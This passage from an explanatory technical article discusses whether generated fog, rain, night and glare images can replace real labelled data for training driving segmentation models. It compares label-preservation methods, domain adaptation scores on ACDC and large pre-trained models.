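The clear image also doesn't record the true brightness of lamps that saturate the sensor. A lamp twice as bright as the sensor's limit looks the same in the photograph as one a thousand times as bright as the limit, but their reflections in a wet road differ. If the road reflects a twentieth of the light, the first lamp's reflection is a dim patch at a tenth of the limit, and the second's is a saturated white area. Lens flare has the same problem, because its strength depends on the lamp's true brightness. In a daytime photograph the lamps are off, so a generator that turns day into night has to invent which ones are on.

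Many video generators follow a depth map and an outline drawing of the original scene. Ning and colleagues point out that this guidance interferes with generating reflections, because the depth map of a dry street shows a flat road, while a puddle in the same place would show an upside-down house with its own edges. They avoid the problem by giving their model the original video and training it on real wet roads.

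Glare caused problems even in the input videos. The clear videos used in the first round of training came from another generator and lacked realistic glare. When the resulting model received real clear videos, bright areas could lead it to draw unnatural rain or snow. A second round with more realistic inputs made the model more tolerant of glare, but nobody has used the model to show that a perception model trained on synthetic glare handles real glare better.

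### Images that no longer fit their labels

A generated image is useful for training only if it matches its label. If the generator leaves out a labelled pedestrian, the model learns to identify a patch of bare road as a person, and if the generator adds an unlabelled pedestrian, the model learns to treat that person as road.

Ning and colleagues measured how often this might happen by using SAM 3 to outline lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles before and after the conversion. The average IoU between the two sets of outlines was 0.54, and it rose to 0.69 after they trained the generator with a reward for preserving these objects. SAM 3's own errors may account for some of the remaining difference. But a label that fits its object with an IoU of 0.69 is poor for training segmentation.

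The Bosch team dealt with the problem by limiting the diffusion model's influence on important objects. In the blended image, each pixel is

I_B = w·I_D + (1 − w)·I_S

where I_D is the diffusion model's version and I_S is CARLA's. The weight w is 0.9 for buildings and sky and 0.8 for the road, but only 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists and 0.1 for cars. This keeps the cars where the labels say they are, at the cost of leaving them looking simulated. On a wet road it can also produce a car from one image above a reflection from the other.

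NVIDIA's filter looks for objects that disappear or change shape during a video. Its instructions don't include comparing the video with the labels, so it could miss a labelled pedestrian who is absent throughout. Running a detector over the generated video would catch some of these cases in clear scenes, but in thick fog the detector may also miss pedestrians who are there.

Labels can also become wrong when no object has moved. In *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that mild simulated weather doesn't prepare a lidar model for severe weather, while strong distortions change the data so much that the labels no longer describe it. Strong distortions cause the same problem in camera images. In simulated fog with an attenuation coefficient β of 0.06 per metre, which gives a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian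 80 m away keeps less than 1 percent of their original contrast. A difference of 50 brightness levels shrinks to 0.4 of a level and is lost in rounding, but the pixels are still labelled "person".

A program that renders fog computes the transmission at every pixel, so it can mark the invalid regions automatically, whereas ACDC needed two rounds of human labelling. A generative model doesn't compute transmission, so it can't mark them this way.

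### Adapting to unlabelled images

Domain adaptation uses real images of the condition but no labels for them. A typical method trains a model on both labelled clear images and pseudo-labels for the adverse ones. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight methods for adapting the DeepLabv2 network from Cityscapes to ACDC. The network scored 38.0 percent without adaptation, and six of the eight methods lowered that score. The best method, FDA, reached 45.7 percent, a little below the 47.1 percent that the same network scored when trained on 100 labelled ACDC images.

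FDA gives a clear image the broad patterns of colour and brightness of an adverse one, while keeping its edges and its label. Although it lost on average, it did better on the people whom a car must not hit:

| DeepLabv2 | Sky | Pavement | Person | Rider | Mean of all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, no adverse labels | 54.7 | 34.7 | 47.0 | 28.5 | 45.7 |
| 100 adverse labels | 87.7 | 54.8 | 42.5 | 16.5 | 47.1 |
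| 1,600 adverse labels | 92.5 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 26.5 | 55.3 |

FDA keeps training on Cityscapes, which has many more labelled pedestrians and cyclists than a hundred ACDC images. For riders, FDA even beat the version trained with 1,600 adverse-condition labels. A team choosing between the two in 2021 would have chosen differently depending on whether it compared mean scores or scores for people.

Scores have risen by 30 points since then. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, list the results of later methods on the same test:

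| Method | Published | mIoU, percent |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 2020 | 45.7 |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 2022 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | 70.4 |
| CoDA | 2024 | 72.6 |
| WA2Net | 2025 | 73.8 |
| ICM | 2026 | 75.7 |

The last of these scores is slightly above the 75.0 percent that HRNet reached in 2021 with all 1,600 labels. W-ControlUDA, which generates adverse images with a diffusion model, scored 72.8 percent, about the same as methods that don't generate any.

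ICM is designed to stop a model from confusing large surfaces such as road, pavement and sky. Within one image, it copies patches that the model classifies with high confidence over patches of the same class that it classifies with low confidence. It then trains the model to make the same predictions for the altered image as for the original. Adding ICM to an otherwise identical system raised its score by between 1.3 and 2 points. Much of the progress in the table comes from better networks, and ICM uses DINOv3, which was trained on an enormous collection of unlabelled web images.

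The classes still differ in the same direction as in 2021. ICM scores higher than HRNet trained with full labels on people (77.2 against 75.5 percent) and riders (60.4 against 54.0), but far lower on sky (77.4 against 96.1). Li and colleagues suspect that their method is less effective on very dark nights, when sky and trees are hard to tell apart. For a car, confusing sky with trees is probably more acceptable than failing to recognise people or riders.

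Adaptation doesn't always close this much of the gap. In *FRIEREN* (2025), a model that scored 81.9 percent on Cityscapes scored only 61.9 percent on ACDC, and adaptation without labels raised that to only 66.1 percent.

As with cheaper labels, the saving depends on how the crew finds fog. At the rates assumed earlier, leaving out the labels saves 95 percent of the cost of a foggy scene if the crew follows fog forecasts, but only 37 percent if it comes across fog by chance.

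### Large models with no adverse images in their driving data

Some recent models are trained without any images of the condition, labelled or unlabelled. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of such methods, attributes much of the recent progress to a shift towards large pre-trained models. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, combine two of these models, CLIP and DINOv2. They leave both unchanged and train only the parts that connect them and produce the segmentation, on Cityscapes alone.

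On ACDC, the new model, trained without any foggy driving images, scores 83.7 percent in fog, well above the 74.7 percent for HRNet trained with all the adverse-condition labels. It is close to HRNet in snow (75.3 against 76.3 percent) but behind in rain (74.2 against 77.7) and at night (57.9 against 65.3).

Small differences between such scores mean little because the papers use different parts of ACDC and different settings. Bai and colleagues list REIN at 55.9 to 79.5 percent depending on the condition, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 77.6 percent that Shapiro and colleagues give. Both papers show the weakness at night.

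### The case for synthetic data

Those who expect synthetic data to suffice can point to how quickly the gap between artificial and real images has narrowed. GTA5 is a set of 24,966 labelled images from a video game. Bai and colleagues list a 2019 model trained on it that scored 31.8 percent on Cityscapes, a set of real street images. Their own newer model, also trained on GTA5, scores 71.3 percent. Proponents can argue that if a model can learn to label German streets from a game set in a fictional American city, it should also be possible to get from synthetic fog to real fog.

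They can add that recording drives will never cover every combination of conditions, while a generator can produce a cyclist in fog at night as often as a team wants. A small amount of well-chosen data may be enough. Ren and colleagues added generated clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns, which made up 2 percent of the training set. In scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, the errors of a model that predicts the car's path fell by 11 percent. In another test, training on 1,000 hand-labelled clips plus generated ones worked about as well as training on 9,300 hand-labelled clips alone. On this view, a company needs labelled real images of fog only for testing.

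Both results depend on a lot of real data. The clips in the second test were generated from the maps and boxes of 52,000 other real recordings, which a program had labelled. The model trained on GTA5 contains CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from real photographs, surely including many of fog. A narrower claim is more convincing: a huge collection of unlabelled real images, together with synthetic or clear-weather labels, may replace labelled images of the rare condition.

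The ACDC scores already support that for fog, but not yet for night. They can't show whether it holds for glare or wet roads, because ACDC doesn't score those separately. In the Bosch experiment, the most direct comparison of real and synthetic images for segmentation, real snow images raised the score by 5.6 points and synthetic ones by less than one. Its simulator and diffusion model are already old, so today's video generators might do better in the same test. To find out, researchers would need to tune one large model once on generated images and once on the same number of real ones, and score distant pedestrians separately in each condition.
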